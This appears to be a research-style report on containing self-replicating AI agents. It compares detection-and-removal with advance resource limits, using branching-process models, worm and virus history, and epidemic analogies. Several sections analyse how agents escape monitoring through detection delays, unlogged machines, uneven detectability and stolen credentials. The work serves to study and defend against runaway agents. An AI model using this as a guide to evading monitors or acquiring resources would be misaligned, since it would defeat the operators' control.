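# Containing self-replicating AI agents: removal after detection versus resource limits set in advance

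## Self-replicating agents and the two ways of containing them

A self-replicating software agent is a running program that pursues a task and can start other programs able to do the same. Some are already in daily use. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, can pass parts of a job to helper agents, which can in turn start their own helpers. For example, a helper reviewing a codebase can start a separate checker for each fault it finds. In late November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, helpers could be nested up to three layers below the main conversation by default, and Claude Code could not start another helper while 20 were running. Anthropic set no limit on the total number of helpers a session could start.

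These defaults have changed several times. Anthropic first let helpers start helpers in June 2026, with a limit of five layers "to prevent runaway concurrent trees", according to its *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026). In July it added the cap of 20 and switched nesting off unless the user turned it on, as Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) describes. By November nesting was back. Codex, OpenAI's rival tool, has tighter defaults of six open agents and one layer of helpers. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated fan-out. A vague request is therefore enough to make agents multiply, even when no program is malicious.

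In this report, an *agent* is a running program that pursues a task and can start other agents able to do the same. *Spawning* means starting a new agent through a tool or service that the parent already has. A *copy* is a new agent that can itself start others, and it need not be identical to its parent. Claude Code withholds the spawning tool at the bottom layer, so an ordinary helper there is not a copy. Codex has only a single layer, so it allows no copies. *Purging* means removing agents after a person or monitoring program has detected them. A *resource limit* is a bound on what agents can use to run or multiply (processor time, money, slots, layers), which the operator sets before seeing any misbehaviour.

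### What "contained" can mean

Containing a population of self-replicating agents can mean three different outcomes: the population dies out, its size stays under a bound without ever reaching zero, or the total harm it does over its lifetime stays under a bound. Suppose for now that harm is proportional to agent-days, where one agent-day is one agent running for one day, and that an operator will tolerate at most 20 agents at once and 1,000 agent-days in total.

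In a relay, an agent runs for a day, starts one successor and ends, and each successor does the same. The population never exceeds one, but it never dies out, and it passes the limit on harm on day 1,001. In a burst, one agent runs on the first day and the number doubles daily to 32 on the sixth, at the end of which the operator finds and removes them all. This population breaks the limit on size but is extinct after 63 agent-days, well inside the limit on harm. Twenty agents that run for 100 days and then stop on their own stay within the limit on size and die out, but they do twice the tolerable harm (own calculation).

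If every running agent does at least some minimum of harm each day, the bound on total harm is the most demanding of the three, because a population that can use only 1,000 agent-days must die out and can never exceed 1,000 members. This connection between running time and harm fails when a single action can do a lot of damage. An agent can delete the only copy of a database in a few seconds, so counting agents does not help limit the damage.

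Claude Code's cap of 20 limits only the number of helpers running at once, and does so somewhat loosely. Resuming a finished helper takes up a slot without checking the cap, so the number running can exceed 20, and one mode of the program is exempt. A different rule restrains the cumulative total by counting the helpers' requests toward the same usage limits as the user's own conversation. OpenClaw, another agent program, allows each agent five active children by default, so the overall limit rises with the number of agents that can have children.

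### The branching process

The simplest mathematics for such a family is the *branching process*, a random model in which each member independently leaves some number of successors. Francis Galton and Henry Watson worked on it in the 1870s to find out how surnames disappear. A small family tree takes two lines:

```
A → B, C
B → D, E     C → none
```

Suppose agent A starts agents B and C, B starts D and E, and C ends or is removed before starting any. The agents that an agent starts are its successors, and an agent that keeps running after making copies also counts as one of its own successors. The *offspring mean*, m, is the average number of successors per agent.

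The long run depends almost entirely on whether m is above one. Starting from a single founder, the expected size of generation n is mⁿ. The chance that any member of a generation is alive cannot exceed the expected number alive, so with m = 0.8 the chance that the family lasts 20 generations is at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. This limit shrinks toward zero with each further generation, so extinction is certain. Extinction is also certain at m = 1, even though the expected size stays at one, because the actual size fluctuates and the family cannot recover once it reaches zero. The only exception at m = 1 is a family whose size never fluctuates because each member always leaves exactly one successor, like the relay above.

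Above one, extinction is possible but no longer certain. Say an agent leaves no successor with probability 0.3, one with probability 0.2 and two with probability 0.5, so that m = 1.2. Write q for the *extinction probability*, the chance that the descendants of one founder eventually all disappear. The family dies out if the founder leaves nobody, or leaves one successor whose line dies out, or leaves two whose lines both do:

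q = 0.3 + 0.2q + 0.5q²

The solutions are 1 and 0.6, and the smaller one is the probability that a single escaped agent of this kind would vanish by chance. If ten of them started independently, the probability that all would vanish is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent (own calculation).

Whether m, the average number of copies each agent makes, exceeds one determines whether a family of agents can escape extinction, but it is a poor guide to harm. When m is below one, the expected number of agents that ever exist, including the founder, is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m), which is 5 at m = 0.8 and 100 at m = 0.99. At m = 1 the family is still sure to die out, but the expected total is infinite because rare families grow enormous first. An operator who cares about accumulated damage therefore wants m well below one.

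Purging lowers m, the mean number of successors per agent, because an agent removed early leaves fewer successors. It leads to extinction if it keeps m at one or below. A resource limit can work without changing m beforehand. If a founder and its descendants draw on one fixed allowance, the family stops when the allowance runs out, whatever m was until then. The plain branching process does not describe this case because it treats agents as independent, whereas resources that one agent uses from a shared allowance are no longer available to the others.

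### Worms and permits

Both strategies are older than language models. In the early 1970s Bob Thomas, at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, a demonstration program that moved from computer to computer over the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson made a version that sometimes also replicated itself, and another program, Reaper, which moved through the network finding copies of Creeper and logging them out, was an almost pure example of purging. Shoch and Hupp (1982) give this account in *The "Worm" Programs*. Their own experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto are more instructive because one of them went wrong.

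Shoch and Hupp used "worm" to mean a single computation spread over several machines. Xerox had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, many of them idle at night. Each segment of a worm ran on one machine and stored the number of machines the whole worm should occupy. The segments sent each other status reports, and when one stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and copied the program onto it. The worm therefore had a size limit set in advance, but the segments enforced it themselves, based on what each could observe. Shoch and Hupp give the example of a two-segment worm on a cable with a repeater in the middle. If the repeater is disconnected, each segment stops receiving reports from the other and starts a new segment on its own side. When the repeater is reconnected, the network has two worms of two segments each.

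One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running. By morning dozens of machines had crashed, and whenever somebody restarted one, the worm soon took it over and it crashed again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that it could no longer start properly and the worm kept looking for replacements. Some of the machines that might still be running segments were in locked rooms. As a precaution, Shoch and Hupp had built in a special packet that told every running segment to stop, whatever else it was doing. They sent it and all worm activity stopped, but by then about 100 machines around the building had crashed. They later added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down a worm that outgrew its limits.

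This was mostly a success for purging, and an unusually easy one, because a single message reached every copy and every copy obeyed it. It also shows the difference between two of the meanings of containment, removing the agents and preventing damage, since the population went to zero only after the damage had happened.

The worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in November 1988 had no built-in stop packet, and it spread to thousands of computers on the internet. Morris did not want copies to pile up and slow a machine down, because that would reveal the worm, so the worm asked each computer whether it already held a copy. An administrator could have blocked the worm by making a computer falsely answer "yes". According to the federal appeals decision in his case, *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), Morris therefore had the worm copy itself anyway on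 every seventh "yes". *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) gives a slightly different rule. One worm in seven skipped the check for rivals and became "immortal", taking no further part in removing duplicates, while a worm that lost the check did much of its other work before quitting. Spafford was working from the decompiled program, so his version is probably more exact.

Either way, the worm had a built-in way of removing copies of itself that missed one copy in seven. Morris relied on ordinary shutdowns, every week or two, to clear the rest. That would have worked if reinfection were infrequent. At one arrival an hour, a computer that ran for ten days between restarts would accumulate about 34 permanent copies, even if all the others quit immediately (own calculation). Morris had badly underestimated the reinfection rate, and machines slowed to a stop.

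People worked quickly to remove the worm. Spafford reports that a group at Berkeley had interim measures ready by five the next morning, less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery, and that a simpler remedy from Purdue followed that evening. Sites that had disconnected from the network to quarantine themselves were slow to receive the advice. Morris and a friend also sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but by the Second Circuit's account it arrived too late because the network was clogged. The people trying to remove the worm depended on the same network capacity it was using up. Dealing with the worm cost each installation between $200 and more than $53,000.

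Some of the overloaded machines failed only when they ran out of memory or room for further processes, which was a limit nobody had chosen for the purpose. In a message that appears in Johnson (1994), *Info on Telescript*, Ashley McClenaghan called the outcome a "crash-limited number of clones". McClenaghan was explaining why a new system, Telescript, needed a secure way to stop agents before that point.

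Telescript was a programming language from the company General Magic for agents that travelled between computers to do tasks such as shopping and booking tickets. White (1996) describes its safeguard, the permit, in *Mobile Agent White Paper*. A permit could cap an agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and its total computation, which White calls its allowance. An agent could create other agents only if its permit allowed it to. It could give them only capabilities it had itself, and it had to share its allowance with them. If each agent needs at least one unit of computation to do anything, an agent that starts with 100 units and all its descendants can therefore total at most 100 working agents (own calculation). A cap on lifetime alone would not limit the total this way if each new agent started with a full lifetime of its own.

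An agent could read its permit but not enlarge it. The engine, the program that ran the agents, blocked any action that the permit did not allow and destroyed any agent that exceeded a quantity set in its permit. Telescript thus removed agents too, but it did so when they exceeded a measured limit, so nobody had to judge whether an agent was suspicious. The agent's owner, the place it visited and the surrounding region of the network could each issue a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. A patent by White, Helgeson and Steedman covers overuse whether "unauthorized or inadvertent". Telescript is weaker evidence than the two worms because White was describing his own company's product, for an electronic marketplace that by his own account did not yet exist, and because the scheme assumes that no agent can tamper with the engine.

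### The question

Can an operator contain self-replicating agents by finding and removing them as they appear, or must it limit in advance the resources they can use?

The best short argument for purging is that it leaves useful agents alone, while a limit applies to every agent. Telescript's engine would destroy a legitimate shopping agent that exceeded its allowance as readily as a rogue one, and a Claude Code user with a large but sensible job runs into the cap of 20. Purging also doesn't have to be perfect. If it keeps the average agent from leaving more than one successor, the population will eventually die out, and it can do this even when the agents have found a resource that nobody thought to ration.

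The argument for resource limits is that they do not depend on recognising a bad agent or reaching it in time. The people fighting the Morris worm had a first remedy within half a day, but by then the worm had spread across the network. A shared allowance of 100 units stays at 100 units even if new copies appear every second and no one is watching, provided that the agents cannot get more resources elsewhere.

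## Removing agents after they are found: the basic growth model

Purging works if agents disappear faster than they multiply. The nearest published model of that race comes from Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, who study AI agents that acquire computing resources and use them to run more agents. In their baseline case the agents work independently. During an interval of average length τ, each of N agents makes one attempt to add to the population. The attempt succeeds with probability p (q in their notation), and a success adds κ agents on average. Over the same interval a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears. The population therefore changes at the rate

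τ dN/dt = N(κp − μ)

and expected numbers grow if p is above μ/κ and shrink if it is below. If a success adds two agents on average and 30 percent of agents disappear per interval, the tipping point is a success rate of 15 percent (own calculation). The size of the population drops out of the condition, so ten agents and ten thousand grow or shrink at the same percentage rate.

Crawley and Tanaka keep the model this simple by assuming that the mix of agents is fixed, that the same fraction is lost at every population size, and that resources are plentiful enough that κ never falls. They call it a toy theory and do not offer precise predictions. Another drawback for judging purging is that μ covers agents that exhaust their computing budget or lose their credentials as well as agents that defenders discover. A computing budget is a resource limit, so μ combines the effects of both strategies.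 A model with only copying and detection avoids this problem.

### Copying against detection

Divide time into periods of equal length, say an hour each. In every period each agent makes one copy with probability c, the *creation probability*. The operator then searches, and finds and removes each agent, old or new, with probability d, the *detection probability*. Starting from N agents, the expected number after copying is N(1 + c). Each of these escapes the search with probability 1 − d, so the expected number at the end of the period is N(1 + c)(1 − d). Dividing by N gives the *growth factor*:

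g = (1 + c)(1 − d)

Expected numbers fall when g is below one. That requires 1 − d to be smaller than 1/(1 + c), or equivalently

d > c/(1 + c)

Both formulas also hold when agents make several copies at a time, if c is the average number of copies each agent makes per period.

| Average copies per agent per period | Agents before the search, per agent at the start | Share the operator must exceed in finding them |
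|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 75% |
| 9 | 10 | 90% |

(Own calculation.)

If each agent makes at most one copy per period, the population can at most double in that period. Removing half of a doubled population returns it to its original size, so a search that finds each agent with probability 0.5 is enough to stop growth, however reliably the agents copy. When c = 1 and d = 0.5, g is exactly one, which is still low enough for extinction.

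When each agent makes nine copies per period, one agent becomes ten, and a detector that catches half of them leaves five on average. To shrink the population, the operator must miss fewer than one agent in ten, or fewer than one in a hundred if each agent makes 99 copies. A detector that misses 5 percent can keep the population from growing only if each agent makes at most 19 copies per period (own calculation). The detection rate an operator needs therefore depends on how fast the agents copy themselves.

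Similar arithmetic applies to refusing copies instead of removing them. In a model from *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), each agent attempts b copies and the surrounding software approves each attempt with probability p. A family can escape whenever p is greater than 1/b, however many requests the software refuses. With nine attempts per agent, the software has to refuse at least 89 percent, while the search in the basic model has to remove more than 90 percent (own calculation). The two figures differ slightly because the parent in the basic model keeps running alongside its copies.

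The basic condition also assumes that the search reaches copies in the period when they first appear. Suppose it reaches only agents that were running at the start of the period, and they copy themselves before the operator removes them. Then g = 1 + c − d, which Crawley and Tanaka's equation also gives over one short interval, and d has to exceed c. This hardly matters when there is little copying. At c = 0.1, the operator needs a removal rate above 10 percent instead of 9.1 percent. At c = 1, no search is good enough, because even if the operator removes every parent in every period, each leaves one copy behind (own calculation).

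*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of malicious instructions that spread between OpenClaw agents, projects an outbreak among 40,000 agents in which each infected agent contacts five others per cycle. The outbreak continues even when half of all infected agents are cleaned each cycle, and the paper concludes that the frequency of cleanup alone cannot prevent it. In the basic model, cleaning half fails if more than one contact in five succeeds, but cleaning more than five-sixths of infected agents each cycle would be enough even if every contact succeeded (own calculation). The paper's general conclusion therefore needs the extra assumption that each newly infected agent has a full cycle to spread before cleanup can reach it. That may well be realistic, but faster cleanup would change the answer.

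### The chance of dying out by luck

The growth factor describes averages, and a single agent may do much worse than average. Take c = 0.5 and d = 0.2, so that g = 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and expected numbers grow by a fifth each period. By the end of one period a founder has left, counting itself if it is still running:

- no agents, with probability 0.12. Either it made no copy and the operator found it (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10), or it made one and the operator found both (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02).
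- one agent, with probability 0.56. Either it made no copy and escaped (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40), or it made one and the operator found just one of the two (0.5 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16).
- two agents, with probability 0.32. It made a copy and both escaped (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8).

As in any branching process, the extinction probability q is the smaller solution of

q = 0.12 + 0.56q + 0.32q²

The solutions are 1 and 0.375. One founder's line therefore dies out with probability 0.375 even though the operator is losing on average. For ten independent founders, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.375¹⁰, about 0.000055, or one in 18,000. Whenever g is above one, the general formula is

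q = d(1 − c + cd) / (c(1 − d)²)

With c still at 0.5, raising the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the extinction probability from 0.14 to 0.80 (own calculation).

A family that has grown to ten agents is in the same position as ten founders, so luck helps the operator only for the first few periods, and it can also mislead. At d = 0.3 the growth factor is 1.05, so detection is too weak to stop growth on average. Yet there is about a 50% chance that three separate escapes by single agents would all die out (own calculation). An operator with that record might reasonably but wrongly conclude that purging was working. When a larger escape came, it would look like bad luck or a new kind of agent, even though neither the agents nor the search had changed.

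### How long a successful purge takes

If d rises to 0.4 and c stays at 0.5, the growth factor is 0.9, so extinction is certain but slow. A population that starts at 1,000 agents takes 66 periods to fall below one expected agent. Its expected total running time is 1,000 + 900 + 810 + …, or 10,000 agent-periods, where an agent-period is one agent running for one period. About half of that running time falls in the first seven periods.

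| Detection probability | Growth factor | Periods until 1,000 agents fall below one expected agent | Expected agent-periods in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.975 | 273 | 40,000 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 66 | 10,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 25 | 4,000 |

(Own calculation, with c = 0.5.)

When the fraction of agents removed is just above the required third, a small increase greatly reduces their total running time. Raising the fraction from 0.35 to 0.40 cuts that total by three-quarters. At 0.35, the agents eventually die out, but they can still run for forty agent-periods for each agent present at the start.

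Agents may still be running after the expected number falls below one. At d = 0.4, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one is still running after 66 periods, and it takes about 99 periods to be 99 percent sure that none are (own calculation). It would therefore be a mistake to stop searching when the last visible agent disappears.

### Half-lives and doubling times

Real agents do not wait for the operator's next round. If copying and removal both go on continuously, let each agent make copies at an average rate λ and let the operator remove each agent at a rate δ. The expected population is then

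N(t) = N(0)e^((λ − δ)t)

which falls if δ is larger than λ. Without any removal the population would double every ln 2/λ. An agent's half-life, the time after which it has an even chance of having been found, is ln 2/δ. The condition for a shrinking population is thus that an agent's half-life before removal must be shorter than the population's doubling time without removal.

The same rule, expressed in periods, is that an agent's half-life must be shorter than the time the population takes to double when left alone. At c = 0.5 the population doubles in about 1.7 periods, so a half-life of 3.1 periods (d = 0.2) is too long and one of 1.4 periods (d = 0.4) is short enough (own calculation). Averages are often easier to work with. If an agent makes a copy every ten minutes on average, the operator has to remove agents within ten minutes on average. A monitoring team that reads the previous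 day's logs each morning is too slow to contain such a population, however good its judgment is.

Network worms illustrate how fast removal may have to be. Serazzi and Zanero's *Computer Virus Propagation Models* reports that the Code Red worm of 2001 doubled about every 37 minutes, and that Slammer, in January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds. To keep the number of infected machines constant, people would have had to clean about two-thirds of them every hour for Code Red and more than 99 percent every minute for Slammer (own calculation). Slammer reached over 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The defence that could have worked was installing a patch beforehand, and one for the flaw Slammer used had been available for months.

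Most computer viruses were nowhere near as fast, and against them removal had a real chance.

### Kephart and White's virus models

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, researchers at IBM (a different White from the one who described Telescript), started publishing models of virus spread in 1991. Serazzi and Zanero call their work the first complete application of mathematical models to the subject. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, describe a version close to the basic model. A machine is either infected or clean. An infected machine has some probability each day of passing the virus to another, which they call the birth rate, and some probability of being discovered, the death rate. The virus has a chance to spread if the birth rate is higher, though it may still die out early, and it is certain to die out if the death rate is higher.

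White and colleagues illustrate both cases with simulations of 100 machines. With a birth rate 10 percent below the death rate, the virus reaches a few machines and vanishes. With a birth rate five times the death rate, the number of infected machines rises and then levels off as clean machines become scarce. If every machine were equally likely to come into contact with every other, it would level off at 80 percent of machines (own calculation). A cleaned machine can be infected again, so the virus can circulate indefinitely.

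This levelling off is the main difference from agents that start new agents. A virus converts machines that already exist, whereas a copied agent adds to the population, and the basic model sets no limit on how large that population can grow. Some recent work on language-model agents still follows the virus pattern. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, models a harmful state that passes between existing sessions, which can later recover or be reset. Because no new agents are created, this kind of model can describe harm spreading through a fixed population but not the growth of the population itself.

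The shape of the network also helped the people fighting viruses. In the early 1990s most users swapped diskettes within small groups, and Kephart and White found that infections spread much more slowly than exponentially under those conditions, sometimes roughly linearly. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie, 2006) gives a condition for networks of any shape, in a model where cured machines stay immune. A small outbreak stays small if the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate exceeds the network's spectral radius, a measure of how densely it is connected. If every machine has five neighbours, the spectral radius is five, and the condition holds if machines recover more than five times as fast as they infect any one neighbour, which again means that deaths exceed births. The network's shape probably slows agents less, because an agent that can start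 a copy through a tool does not need an uninfected neighbour.

IBM could compare the models with six years of records from several hundred thousand PCs. Fewer than 10 percent of the known viruses had ever turned up in a real incident. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, attribute this partly to birth rates too low for some viruses to survive. Well-prepared organisations saw about one incident per quarter for every thousand PCs, and good anti-virus software and central incident management kept those incidents small. This is the best evidence from this period that purging can work for years.

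It worked less well outside such organisations. White and colleagues, who made anti-virus software, admit that they would have liked to credit it with the decline of some viruses worldwide, but their data did not support this. Even old anti-virus programs could detect all the common viruses, yet some viruses kept spreading while others collapsed. Changes in computers explained the difference. The Brain virus infected the diskettes people used to start their computers, and it declined when computers began to start from hard disks. The Stoned virus could spread only through the main diskette drive and had begun on 5.25-inch diskettes, so it declined as 3.5-inch drives took over. Nobody planned either change as a defence, but both removed something the virus needed to multiply, as a resource limit does.

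The Jerusalem virus is a better example of successful removal after detection. It infected program files, and Windows often would not start on a machine with a virus of this kind in memory. Users then had to remove the virus before they could work again, even if they had not known it was there. In the model's terms, Windows raised the detection probability close to one, and the virus nearly disappeared.

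A single large purge had much less effect. In early 1992 news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe disks on 6 March, and people worldwide bought anti-virus software and checked their machines. They found many viruses, mostly of other kinds; Stoned turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reported incidents fell for a few months and then rose again. This fits the model, because a one-time search reduces N but leaves g unchanged unless people keep searching.

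Kephart and White also proposed that when someone finds an infected machine, people should check its neighbours too. They called the message that prompts this check a "kill signal". They thought these signals might explain why so few machines in well-protected businesses were infected, and they report that an anti-virus policy based on a similar principle worked well in practice.

An agent's natural neighbours are its relatives. Suppose every agent makes exactly k copies per period and the operator has a record of which agent started which. If the operator finds any member of a group consisting of a parent and its new copies, it removes the whole group. A group survives only if all k + 1 members escape detection, so the growth factor becomes (k + 1)(1 − d)^(k+1).

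| Copies per agent per period | Detection needed, removing agents one by one | Detection needed, removing parent and new copies together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% | more than 29% |
| 3 | more than 75% | more than 29% |
| 9 | more than 90% | more than 21% |

(Own calculation.)

This overturns the earlier result that the agents that copy themselves most are the hardest to remove, because an agent with nine copies gives the detector ten chances to find the whole family. The gain depends on complete records and independent detections. If the copies are so alike that a detector that misses one misses them all, the required rate returns to 90 percent. A false alarm also removes ten agents instead of one.

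### The case for purging

In everyday use, the main advantage of purging is that it does not cap useful work. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. A cap of 20 agents would have prevented that, and any cap high enough to allow it would also allow 10,000 agents to do something harmful.

How much of this advantage remains depends on false alarms, which the growth factor does not include. Removing each agent on a coin toss would give d = 0.5, but it would also destroy half of the harmless agents every period. A 1 percent chance per period of wrongly removing a harmless agent leaves an agent with a 100-period job only a 37 percent chance of finishing it. At 0.1 percent, the chance is 90 percent (own calculation). Searching more often shortens the half-life of harmful agents, but it also creates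 more chances to remove harmless ones by mistake.

Purging also doesn't require the operator to predict which resources the agents will use. An operator who rations processor time has to anticipate that agents will need it and every way they could get it. Crawley and Tanaka list several ways a population could add members, including stealing credentials, using other people's computers and recruiting AI systems that are already running. A limit on the operator's own machines does not restrict agents on someone else's. If a detector responds to what agents do, the same detector can work in all of these cases, as long as the operator can observe the agents there and has the power to remove them.

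Purging remains useful even when it starts late. Because g does not depend on the size of the population, ten times as many agents take only about 22 more periods to clear at g = 0.9, although they do ten times the harm in the meantime (own calculation). An operator can also improve a detector during an outbreak, and the improvement applies at once to every agent already running. A resource limit introduced at that point may not stop agents that already have the resources they need.

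The case for removing agents after detection is strong when they copy slowly. If agents copy once a day and an operator finds half of them within a few hours, the operator needs little else to make them die out. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the agents do before then.

### The model's assumptions

The basic model owes its short formulas to several assumptions:

- Every agent has the same creation and detection probabilities, and these never change. In particular, searching stays as fast and as thorough when there are a million agents as when there are ten, which is unlikely when detection is late, uneven or short of capacity.
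- Agents copy and escape independently. They do not help each other, and finding one provides no clue to the others.
- Removal is final. A removed agent leaves nothing behind that could start it again.
- Agents never run out of resources. This makes the model too pessimistic about large populations, since growth has to slow down eventually.
- The operator can tell what counts as one agent. The sums change if many agents share a component whose removal stops all copies at once.
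- All agents descend from the founders, and no new ones arrive from elsewhere.

Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, shows how much depends on the last of these. Suppose authorised coding agents copy themselves to share a large job, and a small fraction of the copies start to spawn where they should not. Monitoring removes the stray copies quickly enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every stray family dies out. But the authorised population keeps producing new ones. If ten arrive per period and g is 0.9, the number of stray agents settles at about 100 instead of falling to zero (own calculation). If the authorised population grows without limit and its output of stray copies grows with it, the expected number of stray agents also grows without limit. In both cases harm keeps accumulating, even though every stray family is eventually removed. Cadotte shows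 that in this model the expected total running time of the stray agents is finite only if the expected number of new arrivals over all time is finite.

The basic model's conclusions also depend on its assumption that there is only one kind of agent. Cadotte constructs two sets of reproductive rules that would each drive a population to extinction on their own but double it every generation when they alternate. This cannot happen in the basic model, because two growth factors below one always multiply to less than one. It requires at least two classes of agent, so that one set of rules can move agents into the class that multiplies under the other. An operator who tests two purging policies separately and then switches between them could therefore end up with a growing population.

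## When detection is late, uneven or short of capacity

The basic model assumes that the operator has the same chance of finding every agent in every period, starting with the period in which the agent first runs. Real searches take time, miss some agents more often than others and produce more alerts than people can handle. A more sensitive detector (one with a higher detection probability d) can fix uneven detection if the improvement extends to the agents that are hardest to find, but it does little about a fixed delay, agents beyond the reach of any search, a shortage of people to act on alerts or a steady supply of new agents. It can make things worse if it also raises more false alarms.

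### Delay

Suppose the operator finds every agent without exception, but only after it has run for L periods. An agent that makes c copies per period on average has made cL copies by then, so containment requires

cL < 1

At c = 0.5, L has to be under two periods. If the operator detects every agent but takes four periods to remove it, each agent leaves two copies and the population still grows by about 35 percent per period, compared with 50 percent if nobody removed anything (own calculation).

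Part of the delay usually comes after the alert. If agents copy themselves every two hours on average, and people need 90 minutes to confirm an alert and shut an agent down, the detector has to raise the alert within 30 minutes on average. If confirmation takes two hours, even an instant alert is too late (own calculation). In *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests*, Paarporn and Xu include a similar minimum delay in their model of computer security. Spending more on detection and recovery shortens the average recovery time, but never below one unit of time. They assume this minimum rather than derive it, which is reasonable if a person has to approve each removal.

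The same condition applies to diseases that spread before symptoms appear. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, write R₀ for the average number of people one case infects if nobody intervenes, and θ for the share of those infections that happen before symptoms or without any. If health workers isolate everyone the moment symptoms appear, they can stop the outbreak when θ < 1/R₀. This means that R₀θ, the number of people each case infects before anyone can notice, has to be below one. For agents, the corresponding number is cL. If isolation prevents only a fraction ε of the later infections, the condition becomes

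R₀(1 − ε + εθ) < 1

For SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003, Fraser and colleagues use estimates of R₀ between 2 and 4 from Hong Kong and put θ below 11 percent. With R₀ at 4 and θ at 11 percent, isolation that is 90 percent effective brings the left-hand side down to 0.80, but at 75 percent it is 1.33 and the outbreak grows. For pandemic influenza they put θ between 30 and 50 percent, so even perfect isolation fails if R₀ is above 3.3 at the low end of that range or above 2 at the high end (own calculation). They conclude that θ may matter as much as R₀ for whether an outbreak can be controlled, and that any delay in isolating people raises θ.

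Their work also suggests limits to removing an agent's relatives along with it. In their simulations, tracing and quarantining contacts could reduce transmission up to fourfold further if isolation was more than 90 percent effective. When isolation was less effective, their simpler equations overestimated the benefit, sometimes substantially, because health workers who fail to isolate a case also fail to trace that person's contacts. Similarly, an operator who never finds a parent agent will not look up its copies.

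*Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* (2020) points out that the share of spread that goes unnoticed should rise whenever isolation of visible cases improves. So if undetected agents made most of the recent copies, an operator can't tell from that alone whether purging is failing. The operator also needs to know how many copies each agent was making at the time.

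For computer worms, the permissible delays are short. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated a worm like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected machine trying ten random internet addresses per second. In one defence, every network blocked each infected machine once it was identified. This kept the worm to 1 percent of the machines over 24 hours only if the reaction took less than 20 minutes. The simple condition gives almost exactly the same figure, since at ten attempts per second across 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine hits a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes (own calculation).

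In the other defence, networks block a recognisable pattern in the worm's traffic, so the first detection is enough to stop every copy. This allowed two hours to react. For a worm ten times as fast, keeping infections to 10 percent required a reaction within three minutes when blocking machines one by one and within 18 minutes when blocking the pattern. The advantage disappears if the worm rewrites itself for each new machine, because networks then need a separate pattern to block each copy.

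Both results assume that every network takes part. Moore and colleagues also simulated pattern blocking by only the 100 best-connected networks, which covered 99.7 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines. The faster worm still reached at least 18 percent of these machines, even with a reaction time of under a second. An infected machine could find about two new victims a day through the remaining 0.3 percent of paths (own calculation), and quicker detection made no difference there because nobody was blocking them.

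### Agents that no search reaches

Suppose a fraction u of all new copies is permanently out of the operator's sight, perhaps because they run on a machine that keeps no logs. Even if the operator removes every other copy at once, each hidden agent adds cu hidden copies per period on average. Their number therefore grows by a factor of

1 + cu

If each hidden agent makes c = 0.5 copies per period and a share u = 0.05 of those copies is also hidden, the hidden population multiplies by 1.025 per period and doubles about every 28 periods. Reducing u to 0.01 lengthens the doubling time to about 139 periods but does not stop the growth. Growth is much faster if all copies of hidden agents are hidden too, because the hidden population then multiplies by 1.5 per period, as if there were no search (own calculation).

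By contrast, a detector that misses 5 percent of agents each period purely by chance is just as likely to catch a missed agent in the next period. The growth factor is 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, so 1,000 agents fall to 75, then to about six, then to less than one (own calculation). Both detectors would score 95 percent on a single test. A second search for the missed agents would distinguish them, since it would find nearly all of them if the misses were random and none if the detector always misses the same agents.

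Diseases with some symptomless cases can still die out because infections end on their own, but agents may run indefinitely. If hidden agents stopped after T periods, each would leave cuT hidden copies. At c = 0.5 and u = 0.05, that is fewer than one copy for any lifetime under 40 periods, so the hidden agents would die out (own calculation). A cap on running time, which is a resource limit, would therefore work here without anyone having to find the agents.

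The other remedy is to add a different kind of search. *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (Bomford and O'Brien 2020, written in the 1990s) says that wiping out animals such as feral goats and rabbits requires, among other conditions, that every animal able to breed be at risk. If some animals inherit a fear of traps, trapping alone will never remove them, however many traps there are. Trapping, poison and trained dogs eradicated possums from Kapiti Island in New Zealand because together they put every animal at risk. Similarly, an operator could check billing records as well as logs, which might bring u to zero, whereas making the log search more sensitive would not.

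### Agents that are harder to find than others

Agents can survive a purge even if they are detectable. In a population of 1,000 agents with c = 0.5, 990 might have a detection probability of 0.6 and the other ten a probability of 0.1. If copies inherit their parent's detection probability, the growth factor is 0.6 for the first group and 1.35 for the second.

| Period | Easy to find | Hard to find | Total | Removed during the period |
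|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | – |
| 3 | 214 | 25 | 238 | 323 |
| 6 | 46 | 61 | 107 | 76 |
| 10 | 6 | 201 | 207 | 31 |
| 15 | 0 | 902 | 902 | 101 |

(Own calculation; the figures are expected numbers, rounded.)
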